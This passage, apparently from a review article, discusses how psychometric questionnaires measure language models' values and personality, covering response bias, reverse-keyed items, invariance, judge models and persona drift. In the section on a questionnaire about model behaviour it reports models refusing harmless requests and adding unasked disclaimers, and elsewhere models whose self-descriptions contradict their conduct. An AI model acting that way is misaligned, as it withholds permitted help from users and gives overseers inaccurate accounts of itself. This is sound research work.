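| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
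| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variance between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them only reduced the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74.

Some of the models leaned towards the low end of the scale, so a general tendency to agree, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), can't explain the pattern. More capable models did somewhat better. Among the 46 models with public weights, size made little difference, but the ten proprietary models were less biased. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

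### Why biased answers can look reliable

Response bias also affects internal consistency, the agreement among items that Cronbach's alpha reflects. Before computing it, researchers flip the reverse-keyed answers so that a high number always means more of the trait. In Meyer and colleagues' model, a forward-keyed answer then contains $\theta + b$ and a flipped one $\theta - b$. Two items keyed the same way have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, while two items keyed in opposite ways have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$. If a proportion $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance on a long questionnaire is approximately

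$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

If bias makes up 0.85 of the systematic variance and the trait 0.15, the average covariance is 1.00 with no reverse-keyed items, 0.36 with a quarter reverse-keyed, and 0.15 with half. The respondents' traits are the same in all three cases, but the questionnaire without reverse-keyed items seems to measure something much more coherent.

The data follow this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation among items was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would consider very good. On balanced instruments, alphas fell to around zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. The relationship held under all ten ways of prompting the models, including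 when the answer scale was reversed.

The paper's title calls the apparent profiles of language models "largely a measurement artifact". The evidence for this is strong for comparisons between models on these instruments, but weaker for any particular model, because the 81–90% is a share of the differences between models. If developers trained every model to be about equally agreeable, trait variance between models would be small and bias would dominate, even though each model might still be agreeable. However, the estimated trait levels cluster near the middle of the scale on every trait, where a model that ignored the items would also score, so shared agreeableness is an unlikely explanation.

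Meyer and colleagues point out that a tendency to choose answers that look good would count as trait in their decomposition, since it raises agreement with "I am kind" and lowers agreement with "I am rude". The share that reflects the traits themselves could therefore be smaller than 10–19%.

Their findings do not contradict those of Serapio-García and colleagues, who used a version of the same 300-item inventory. That inventory is nearly balanced, so response bias can't have produced their high alphas. The alphas were probably high because all 1,250 respondents were the same model playing different characters. If the model's bias was about the same for every character, it added little variance, and most of the variance came from differences between the characters.

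For the company, the most useful consequence concerns change over time. If the assistant's bias is 0.5 in both March and September, it cancels out of the comparison, because the change in a forward-keyed answer is

$$(\theta_{\text{Sept}} - \theta_{\text{March}}) + (b_{\text{Sept}} - b_{\text{March}})$$

A constant bias can invalidate a ranking of different models without affecting one agent's record. If the bias changes, it produces the response shift that raises all the intercepts evenly, and no invariance test on forward-keyed items alone can distinguish that shift from drift. With reverse-keyed items, the company could tell them apart, because drift would move answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions.

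### How the PVQ-RR is keyed

Neither of Meyer and colleagues' batteries contained a value scale, and they caution against assuming that the results extend beyond personality and risk. But the PVQ-RR has the design that worked worst in their data, with no reverse-keyed items. Agreement always counts towards the value, even when an item contains a negative. For example, agreeing with "It is important to him never to annoy anyone" indicates more conformity.

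If response bias affects value ratings as it affects personality ratings, the company could learn very little from a high alpha for the three caring items. Centring still helps somewhat because it removes a bias that adds the same amount to every answer.

However, ratings can't go past the end of the scale, so a bias can shift some values less than others. Suppose the assistant's unbiased ratings would be 5.5 for caring and 2 for power, and it picks up a bias of +1. Caring can rise only to 6, the top of the scale, while power rises to 3. The gap between them shrinks from 3.5 to 3, and centring doesn't restore it. A company that saw this would conclude that power had become relatively more important to its assistant. Centring also gives a model that answers 4 to everything a score of 0 on all 19 values, which could be mistaken for a balanced character.

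Opposite values on Schwartz's circle can't fully replace reverse-keyed items, since a respondent can sincerely rate both caring and achievement highly. Writing reversed portraits ("It is not important to her to take care of people she is close to") would mean validating a new questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the direction of the answer scale for half the items instead, which would take less work, though they have not tested it. They did try reversing the scale for all items, but that doesn't separate bias from trait.

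### Testing models against the circle of values

In the main test on values, Rozen and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to six models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They compared the models' answers, from 300 runs under each prompt, with those of the 53,472 people in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data to see whether models rank the values as people do, and whether the models' scores for different values correlate as people's do.

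For many combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the model's ranking of values and the human ranking was above 0.8, although GPT-4 with the plain instructions was far below that. But a model can score well on this measure by putting benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. When GPT-4 answered under different people's names at temperature 0, it gave six values exactly the same average centred score, 0.66. In the human data, the scores for those six values ranged from 0.37 to 0.79.

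Rozen and colleagues compared the correlations using multidimensional scaling, which places the 19 values on a flat map so that values with highly correlated scores lie close together. People's answers produce roughly the circle that Schwartz predicted. The researchers then shifted and rotated each model's map to match the human one as closely as possible, and added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps.

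| What the prompt added to the instructions | Remaining misfit, lowest to highest across models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A character the model had invented | 0.22–0.58 |
| A person who holds a named value | 0.10–0.23 |

Rozen and colleagues conclude that models given plain instructions "cannot be treated as 'individuals' holding a coherent set of value priorities", but that a suitable prompt can produce a population of individuals with coherent values.

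The plain prompt's failure to produce the circle doesn't show that a model's values, if it has any, lack the human structure. Three hundred runs with the same instructions still count as one respondent, so there is hardly any variance in values for the correlations to pick up. A single person who answered the PVQ-RR 300 times in an afternoon would probably not produce a tidy circle either. In some runs, though, the models did rate items for the same value inconsistently, which is a real problem.

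With the value prompts, the question is whether the researchers put in the structure that they then found. Their 20 value descriptions covered all 19 values and animal welfare, so the simulated people were spread around the whole circle. The researchers also found that the model rated the named value highest, its neighbours nearly as high and the values on the far side lowest, roughly along a sine curve. These two facts are enough to produce a circle. If a simulated person whose favourite value lies at angle $\varphi$ gives value $v$ a score proportional to $\cos(\theta_v - \varphi)$, and the favourites are spread evenly, then the correlation between the scores of values $v$ and $w$ across the simulated people is

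$$r_{vw} = \cos(\theta_v - \theta_w)$$

Neighbouring values correlate at almost +1 and opposite values at −1, which is a perfect circle.

So the variation came from the prompts, which spread it evenly. Each prompt named only one value, and the model produced the sine curve by inferring the other 18. Rozen and colleagues are right that this is more than following instructions, because the model has learned that someone who cares about obeying rules probably cares about tradition and probably doesn't crave excitement.

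But the circle in a model's ratings could reflect knowledge about people, or just about words. The prompt for benevolence–caring, "helping and caring for the wellbeing of those who are close", is almost a paraphrase of the PVQ-RR item about taking care of people one is close to. A researcher could check how much of the circle comes from wording by comparing the texts of the 57 items with each other, without asking a model to rate anything. If the similarities between the texts form a circle, the model's ratings add little evidence of a value system.

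The prompts that don't mention values are a fairer test, because the values of a retired teacher or a Ms. Garcia then have to come from the model. In most cases these prompts produced a worse fit. For the smaller Llama model, names alone gave a misfit of about 0.6, compared with less than 0.2 for the value prompts. The Gemma models are an exception. At a temperature of 0.7, the smaller one had a misfit of 0.12 with names and 0.11 with values. Some models can apparently produce something close to the human circle without being given values in the prompt, at least when they are portraying people.

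Even a perfect match would not establish measurement invariance. Comparing the maps shows whether the same values go together, but not whether the items have the same loadings and intercepts, so a 5 from a model could still mean something different from a 5 from a person.

### A shared dimension across 45 questionnaires

If bias and self-presentation drive models' answers, the same differences between models should appear in questionnaires about different topics. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for this pattern in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires about personality, values, emotions, thinking styles and wellbeing. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

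One component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the next largest explained 12.0%. Of the 45 questionnaire scores, 32 had correlations with the main component above 0.5 in absolute value, including scores for empathy, mindfulness and the need for definite answers. Models from the same developer could score far apart on this component, with GPT-5.4 at 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro at −10.34.

To interpret the component, Plisiecki and colleagues asked three raters, who did not know the hypothesis, what they would infer about a respondent who agreed with each item. Models at one end of the component were more willing to endorse items about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other end were more willing to endorse socially desirable items. The raters' judgements explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were linked to the component. The researchers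 also told the models to answer as a typical human. The items on which this most reduced disagreement between models were closely linked to the component, which fits the idea that models differ in how readily they claim human experiences as their own.

This complicates Meyer and colleagues' account, because it is not a simple preference for one end of the scale. A model that refuses to claim feelings will reject both "I often feel sad" and "I often feel joyful", which looks like a bias towards low answers on any scale made up of such items. The same model might agree with nearly every item on a scale about good behaviour. The two studies measured different things and neither tested the other's explanation, but the bias may well depend partly on what the items are about. If so, centring wouldn't remove it from the PVQ-RR. An assistant that became more reluctant to describe itself as having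 experiences would probably lower its ratings for "It is important to her to have a good time" more than its ratings for items about fairness, and its centred hedonism score would fall even if its priorities had not changed.

All 50 respondents were language models, so the 47.1% can't be compared with a figure for people answering the same questionnaires. People also have some shared tendency to give answers that make them look good. The result does show that a difference between two models on one questionnaire often isn't specific to the attribute the questionnaire is named for.

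### Changes of language and wording

A respondent's answers should also not depend on which translation of a questionnaire they read. Unlike most people, a language model can answer in many languages, so researchers can vary the language while keeping the same respondent. Language then replaces the group or the date in Meredith's definition.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Each model answered each statement in a separate call, four times per language, in English, Spanish and French. Between four and five of the ten pairs of models swapped places on an axis when the language changed from English to another, although some of those pairs had been close together to begin with.

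The official translations could have caused the differences between languages, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues also used independent translations, paraphrased the statements and tried a second political questionnaire. The differences persisted each time, but their size and sometimes their direction depended on the wording and the questionnaire. The researchers therefore treat a score as the result of a particular instrument in a particular language, and don't try to say what a model's politics are. They compared scores and rankings without fitting a latent variable, so their work can't show which items changed meaning.

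Weeber and colleagues, whom Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite as a counterexample, found much smaller effects. They used 239 policy statements in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. They had first screened 15 models for robustness and kept only six, which may partly explain this. As a precaution, the company could check whether its assistant gives the same answers to reworded items before relying on any of them.

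In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that language changes the shape of a model's profile. They gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each. None was Schwartz's, but one covered moral concerns that overlap with his values. In Chinese, models tended to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity and lower on fairness. Centring would correct a constant difference between languages, but it would not remove this change in shape.

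The repeated runs agreed closely within each language, and Shao and colleagues could identify individual models from their answers. A company that tested its assistant only in English might see almost identical scores every week and attribute them to the assistant alone, although they depended partly on the language of the test.

Language also affected how many items the models answered. They gave no usable answer to 17.16% of items in English and 9.48% in Chinese, and most often skipped items that ask for a self-description, such as those about extraversion or emotional stability. At those rates, an agent would leave about ten of the PVQ-RR's 57 items blank in English and about five in Chinese. Each value has only three items, so a few blanks can remove a value from the profile. Blanks also change the overall average that the researcher subtracts from every other score.

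## Whether scores match behaviour, and instruments built for language models

Even if the assistant answers all 57 items of the PVQ-RR, gives nearly the same ratings every day and rates the three caring items alike, the company still can't tell whether a higher caring score means that the assistant treats anyone better. To find out, the company needs a criterion, a second measure of the same attribute that doesn't depend on the questionnaire, such as a record of what the assistant does when a client is upset.

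Consistent answers can't replace a behavioural criterion. A model that can tell which value an item is about, and has learned in training how a good assistant describes itself, will give similar answers to all the items for that value, even if its conduct is unrelated to those answers.

### Questionnaire profiles and generated text

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared questionnaire scores with behaviour. They gave eight models with public weights two earlier versions of Schwartz's questionnaire (40 and 21 items) and two personality inventories. To measure behaviour, they used 104 real requests from chat logs and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value if people's scores on that value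 had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their ratings of the reply.

The researchers then calculated how likely each model was to write each reply. To score a model on value $c$, they averaged the logarithms of these probabilities twice, first over the replies to one request that express $c$ and then over the requests:

$$g_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} m_{ci}$$

$m_{ci}$ is the average for request $i$, and $n_c$ is the number of requests with at least one reply that expresses $c$, so every such request counts equally. Each model has two rankings of Schwartz's ten original values, one from its ratings and one from its text. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over the eight models.

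| Comparison | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Generated text and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Generated text and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

A correlation over ten values is noisy for any single model, and the correlations between the text and the 40-item questionnaire ranged from −0.08 to 0.72. Even so, the gap between the first row and the other two is too large to be chance. Power scored higher and hedonism lower in the text than on the questionnaire for all eight models, but the other differences varied from model to model, so no standard correction would repair the questionnaire scores.

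The text measure also has weaknesses, because a reply becomes less probable as it gets longer, and its probability depends on its wording as well as on the value it expresses. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for length, and found the same gap. They also found that people's questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with, which suggests that the questionnaires and the replies have something in common in people.

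Part of the explanation is that the questionnaire items reveal what they measure. The researchers showed the models an item and a definition and asked whether the item measured that attribute. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the requests and replies. A program that only compares texts by meaning matched 77–81% of questionnaire items to the right attribute. This supports the suspicion that the PVQ-RR's wording accounts for some of the circle that Rozen and colleagues found in models' ratings.

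The researchers rewrote the items to hide what they measured, so that "Is talkative", for instance, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the longer personality inventory, the share of variation in ratings explained by the intended trait then fell from 0.49 to 0.24. For the value questionnaire it fell only from 0.53 to 0.43, which could be chance. So the models' recognition of the items clearly affects their personality ratings and probably affects their value ratings.

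Song and colleagues also compared four models before and after instruction tuning. Questionnaire scores for prosocial attributes rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the matching text scores rose in seven and fell in five. Across all ten values, the pattern of change in the questionnaire scores was unrelated to the pattern in the text scores, with an average cosine similarity of −0.10 (1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation). Someone who tracked only the questionnaire would therefore have misjudged how training changed the models' text.

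Personas gave a similar result. When seven of the models answered as, say, a person over 80 or someone with right-wing views, their questionnaire scores moved in roughly the direction in which such people differ from others in the European Social Survey, with an average similarity of 0.60. The probabilities of the models' replies also moved, but their similarity to the survey differences was −0.03.

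### Scales for sexism, racism and morality

Ranking prewritten replies is still not the same as doing a task. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, paired three established questionnaires with tasks that users might give a model, and tested 17 models on both.

| Questionnaire | Task | Measure of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | How far the letters follow gender stereotypes in their choice of words |
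| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to users who say they are white or Black | How much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users are |
| Morality (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity) | Advise on everyday dilemmas | Share of advice that upholds the moral concern, as judged by GPT-4o |

Models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do, and two other predictions from human research also held. But for all three questionnaires, the correlations between test scores and behaviour on the tasks were negative or weakly positive, so some of the models that scored as least prejudiced behaved worst. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safeguards, while a request for a reference letter does not.

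The evidence is less solid for sexism than for racism. The stereotype measure is a ratio of word frequencies, averaged over five kinds of word. The models' scores ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, with a standard deviation between runs of up to 0.14. A ranking based on such small differences is unlikely to correlate strongly with any other measure. The published list of "communal" words, which should be more common in letters about women, also includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Ordinary grammar would therefore raise the ratio for every model, even one that wrote fair letters.

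The behavioural measure of racism does separate the models. The gap in neighbourhood quality was 0.86 for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, then 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 as the versions got larger. Larger models in a family tended to show more of this behaviour, although they scored lower on the racism questionnaire. But a model has to know which neighbourhoods are prosperous to steer people by race, and the gap was only 0.01 for the smallest model in the study, Google's Gemma 3 1B. Larger models may know more about both the cities and which opinions to disown. A behavioural criterion can therefore reflect ability as well as values, so an agent's result could change as it gains skills even if its values stay the same.

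Both studies mostly compare different models. A relationship between respondents can differ from the one within a respondent, as with the typists who make more errors when they hurry, so these correlations don't prove that one assistant's caring score is unrelated to its own conduct over time. But they do mean the company can't assume a relationship. The instruction-tuning result is the closest thing to a test within one system, and the questionnaire failed it.

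### A questionnaire about what models do

Perhaps human questionnaires fail because they ask about human attributes. To test this, Contreras wrote 300 items about what language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He took 12 candidate tendencies from research on AI safety and evaluation. For each, he wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four options each. The statements begin with phrases like "I tend to" and avoid claims about feelings.

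Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. A factor analysis of the statements kept 100 of them and found five factors, which reappeared in the other half of the runs. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor.

To get a criterion, he collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests. A panel of three language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rated all the replies, except that no judge rated replies from its own developer's models. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

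| Factor (what a high score means) | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
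| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

People and judge models mostly agreed about how the tested models behave, but the tested models' descriptions of themselves did not match either set of ratings well. Guardedness is the most informative case because the human ratings were most reliable there. Given that reliability, self-reports and human ratings could have correlated at up to about 0.78, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people found it much more guarded than average. Verbosity is a partial exception, but the confidence interval for its correlation includes zero, and the self-reports did not predict how many words a model wrote.

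With 25 models and 20 requests, the study could have missed moderate relationships for individual factors. The average across all five factors is better established, at 0.09 with an upper limit of 0.18. Borrowed human vocabulary therefore can't be the whole reason for the gap between scores and behaviour.

Writing items for models does not solve the invariance problem. Reverse-keyed statements help separate response bias from the trait, but few of them remain for boldness and verbosity. The agent still has to interpret each statement and the response scale, and both interpretations can change as its memory grows. The five-factor model fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.646, far below the usual 0.90, so a researcher comparing two dates would have trouble at the configural step. The statements and scenarios for the same tendencies also ranked the models in unrelated orders (−0.07), so a company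 that switched formats between March and September could not compare the results.

### Values extracted from what models write

Another approach does without self-report. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, start from an old idea in psychology, the psycho-lexical hypothesis, which holds that language contains words for all the values that matter to its speakers. Psychologists used to comb dictionaries for such words and ask people to rate them. Ye and colleagues instead search text that language models have produced, using further language models at each step:

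1. One model breaks the text into short statements that express a value.
2. Another names the values behind those statements.
3. A filter removes near-duplicates and keeps the name that occurs more often.
4. A scoring model reads each respondent's free text and estimates how strongly it supports each remaining value.
5. A principal component analysis groups the values that rise and fall together.

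The five resulting factors are social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Schwartz's circle has clear counterparts for some of them, such as conformity for rule-following, but none for rationality. The 693 respondents were 33 models, each run with 21 different prompts that push it towards particular values. The factors therefore mix differences between models with differences introduced by the prompts, and they may not describe how one agent changes.

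Ye and colleagues compared their system with Schwartz's in three ways. They checked how well each fits new data in a factor model, how well it helps to steer a model towards human preferences, and how well it predicts safety. For the last of these, a linear formula turns a model's value scores into a single number $s$, and the probability that model $i$ is safer than model $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

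If $s$ is 1 for one model and 0 for the other, the first has a 73% chance of being the safer one. The researchers report that their system did better than Schwartz's on all three tests. The safety test is a weak outside criterion, though, because the value scores come from the models' responses to the same benchmark that supplies the safety scores. If a model explains why it won't help with a crime, its response would probably count as both safe and socially responsible, so the two scores may largely measure the same behaviour.

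The approach has an advantage for repeated testing because the agent never sees a rating scale and so can't start using it differently. But the scores depend on what the agent was writing about. An assistant that welcomed new staff in March and handled complaints in September would get different value scores even if it treated both groups with the same care. The scores also depend on the scoring model, whose judgements matched psychologists' about 90% of the time on values that were not in its training data.

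### Sorting statements into a fixed distribution

In *Q methodology*, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935, respondents don't rate each statement freely but sort all the statements into columns, each with a fixed number of places. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote 140 moral statements covering Schwartz's 19 values and had 35 people and 12 models sort them into columns from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest).

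| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

People moved the statements on a screen. Each model instead returned a complete ranking of the statements, ten times at each of two temperatures, and a program divided each ranking into columns.

A sort with a fixed distribution prevents respondents from rating every item 5. A respondent who becomes more enthusiastic in general produces the same sort as before, because only the order of the items counts. The sort also avoids the ceiling effect that makes centring fail, because caring still ranks above power when a bias shrinks the gap between their ratings.

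The price is that only relative scores remain. Every sort has an average of 0 and the same spread, so an agent that came to care more about all 140 statements, or less about all of them, would show no change. If five caring statements move up into the +4 column, five others have to leave it, and the company can't tell whether the agent values those less. The constraint also distorts correlations. When $k$ scores with equal variances always add up to the same total, their average correlation is

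$$\bar r = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

which is −0.06 for 19 values but −0.33 for the four parts of Schwartz's circle. Opposition between values could then appear in the data because the format requires it, and the ordinary factor model, which lets every item vary freely, no longer applies. Nor does the format protect against a change of meaning in single statements. If "people close to you" comes to mean clients, that statement moves and pushes others out of place.

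Zheng and colleagues found that a model can produce consistent sorts that don't resemble human ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same sort every time (a correlation of 0.997 between runs at temperature 0), but its match with the human structure was 0.07, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was much less consistent, at 0.47, but had the highest match of any model, at 0.37.

Those matches are hard to interpret. The human structure comes from differences among 35 people, while each model's structure comes from differences among ten runs of one prompt, so it mostly reflects the model's random variation. Two of the Qwen models had no variation to analyse because all their runs were identical. A simpler comparison avoids this problem by correlating each model's average sort with the closest of the three viewpoints that the researchers found among the people. The median correlation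 was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33.

The effect of wording is more worrying for a company that wants to track an agent. After the researchers paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average order of statements correlated with the earlier one at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7, based on three runs per wording. Ranking 140 statements at once may be too hard for some models to do reliably. Until rewording leaves the order mostly intact, a new order in September is poor evidence of value drift. The researchers do not claim that a sort predicts conduct.

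### Ambiguous pictures and a scoring model

Projective tests are designed to hide their purpose. A psychologist shows someone an ambiguous picture or an inkblot, or asks them to finish a sentence, and interprets the response. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted these tests in *GenPT* for language models that play a character. They generated new pictures, inkblots and sentence openings so that none could have been in the models' training data. One language model plays the character and responds in its own words. A second model scores the responses, for example rating each story on eight dimensions from 1 to 7, and uses the scores to estimate the character's personality or risk of depression and suicide. *GenPT* doesn't measure values, but an open-ended value test could work the same way.

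The characters had known profiles, so the researchers could check the results, but there were only 15 for personality and 15 for mental health. Questionnaires did better on personality. On depression, which has four levels, the questionnaire identified the right level for 2 of the 15 characters, and the projective test for 3 or 6, depending on the scoring model. Random guessing would get about 4 right.

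Wang and colleagues also told the characters that they were at a job interview or in a confidential counselling session. The suicide questionnaire's scores mostly stayed the same, and most of the answers that changed moved in the healthier direction (71% and 88%). The projective scores for suicide risk showed no consistent shift towards healthier answers, but they agreed with the same test's scores under neutral instructions no better than chance, and sometimes worse. Random scores would also show no consistent shift, so its absence means little here.

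The most useful finding for the company is that whether the character appeared to have changed depended on which model did the scoring. The researchers put a long counselling conversation before the test and measured how far the depression score moved on its scale from 0 to 3. Three small models with public weights scored the same responses. The score moved by an average of 0.80 with Qwen3-8B, 0.07 with Intern-S1-mini and 0.00 with Phi-4-mini.

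### When the judge or the situation changes

Scoring free text with a judging model thus moves the invariance problem from the agent to the judge. Suppose a judge rates how caring the assistant's messages are, from 1 to 6, and the judge's provider updates it between the two dates. The average rises from 3.8 to 4.3. If the company has kept the messages from both months and can still run both versions of the judge, it can rate each month's messages with each version.

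| | March judge | September judge |
|---|---|---|
| March messages | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| September messages | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The change in the messages accounts for 0.1 of the rise and the change of judge for 0.4. If the September judge had given the September messages 4.8, the estimate of the agent's change would be 0.1 with one judge and 0.6 with the other, and the company would need human ratings to decide between them. If the provider has retired the March judge, the right-hand column still allows a comparison using a single judge. Self-report questionnaire scores cannot be corrected this way, because the agent rates itself and nobody can ask the September assistant to apply its March standard. The company could question the March assistant again only if it had saved a snapshot.

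Even if the judge model stays the same, it can still treat two sets of messages differently. In the study by Contreras, the judge models' ratings of verbosity correlated with word counts at 0.87, against 0.44 for human ratings. If the assistant's messages grew longer, a fixed judge's ratings might therefore show a change in character that people would hardly notice. Judges can also share biases with the agent. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed better with the judges' ratings than with people's, though the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.04) in one uncorrected test. A company that checked its questionnaire only against a judge model could mistake a shared bias for evidence of validity, and using several judges would not reveal the bias if they all had it.

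The meaning of a situation can also change. One of the dilemmas in the study by Jung and colleagues asks whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. In March the company's assistant can only give advice about this. By September it may have a skill for filing reports with the personnel department, and the same question may look like a request to file one. A more hesitant reply would then reflect the assistant's new ability, and its loyalty to colleagues may not have changed. The scenario's wording and the judge are the same on both dates, but the scenario no longer measures the same thing.

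## How context, memory and skills alter the answers

After six months of work, the company's assistant has a longer context, a folder of notes and a set of skills. Researchers have added each of these to language models and recorded how the models' answers or behavior changed. Such a change could be value drift, which is a change in the latent value, or a response shift, which is a change in the intercepts, loadings or structure.

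The experiments compare averages, rankings or shares of changed answers, and such comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations. One literature search found no study that fits an invariance model to successive states of a single agent, but an attempt to repeat the search failed, so such a study may exist. For now, any claim about which parameter changed is inferred from the pattern of the change.

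### Conversations and fading personas

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, gave 21 models the 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire after short conversations about grammar, chess, history, a joke or a poem. A second copy of the same model played the user. They asked each item separately at the end of the same conversation, so one answer couldn't affect the next.

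When the models answered without a persona, the researchers ranked each model's ten values after every topic and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the topic made no difference to the order. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had the highest correlation, 0.84, while the largest Llama 2 chat model reached only 0.47. A chat about chess seems unlikely to change what a model prioritises, so these changes in order look more like noise, or like shifts in the intercepts of particular items. Rankings also miss any shift that raises every rating equally, so even Mixtral's answers may have been less stable than 0.84 suggests.

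The researchers then had Mixtral play 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's books and checked whether the characters' ranking on a single value stayed the same from topic to topic. The correlation between topics fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.15 after 43. Each character's ranking of values stayed as consistent as before, but the characters' value profiles became more similar.

To estimate roughly how far the characters drifted, suppose the correlation is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between characters, and the rest comes from topics and noise. As the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.15, the variance between characters fell from 0.72 times the rest (0.42/0.58) to 0.18 times the rest (0.15/0.85). If topics and noise contributed as much variance as before, the variance between characters fell by about three quarters. In the factor model, the latent variance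 $\psi$ shrank because the characters' latent values moved closer together. The company could see the same drop if it had set its assistant's priorities through an instruction that lost influence as the conversation grew. The loadings would also be harder to test, because the covariances used to estimate them shrink with $\psi$.

Those models are long out of date, and newer ones seem better at keeping a persona, at least when they describe themselves. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) held 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the models' prompts described a person with high, moderate or low ADHD symptoms, and a neutral partner kept the conversation going. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model rated itself on a 12-item ADHD scale, scored from 0 to 36. Three language models also rated the conversation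 so far on the observer version of the scale.

| Persona's symptoms | Change in self-report, turn 6 to 18 | Change in observers' rating, turn 6 to 18 |
|---|---|---|
| High | +0.20 | −3.50 |
| Moderate | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| Low | +0.18 | +0.19 |

The self-reports hardly changed, while the observers' ratings showed the stronger personas fading. Agreement among the observers fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, so the later ratings are noisier, but noise alone would not lower the average. In a separate check on 20 texts, the observer models' ratings closely matched those of five psychologists.

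The scale measures symptoms rather than values, but a value questionnaire could behave in the same way. The persona description was probably still in the model's context, and the items ask about much the same things, so the model could answer from the description regardless of its conduct. Similarly, an assistant with a memory file that says it cares about its colleagues could rate caring at 5 every month, even if it had started treating them with less care. If the latent variable is supposed to reflect conduct, its level would then have fallen while the intercepts rose by just enough to offset the fall. An invariance test on the self-reports would not detect this change.

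### Accumulated reading

Reading can change a model's answers even when nobody is trying to persuade it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models whether they supported or opposed 51 political statements on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics. The models then read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched these figures on the web, and answered again. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each action implied a political stance. The table shows how many of the models' answers and actions changed.

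| Model | Answers, after reading | Actions, after reading | Answers, after research | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
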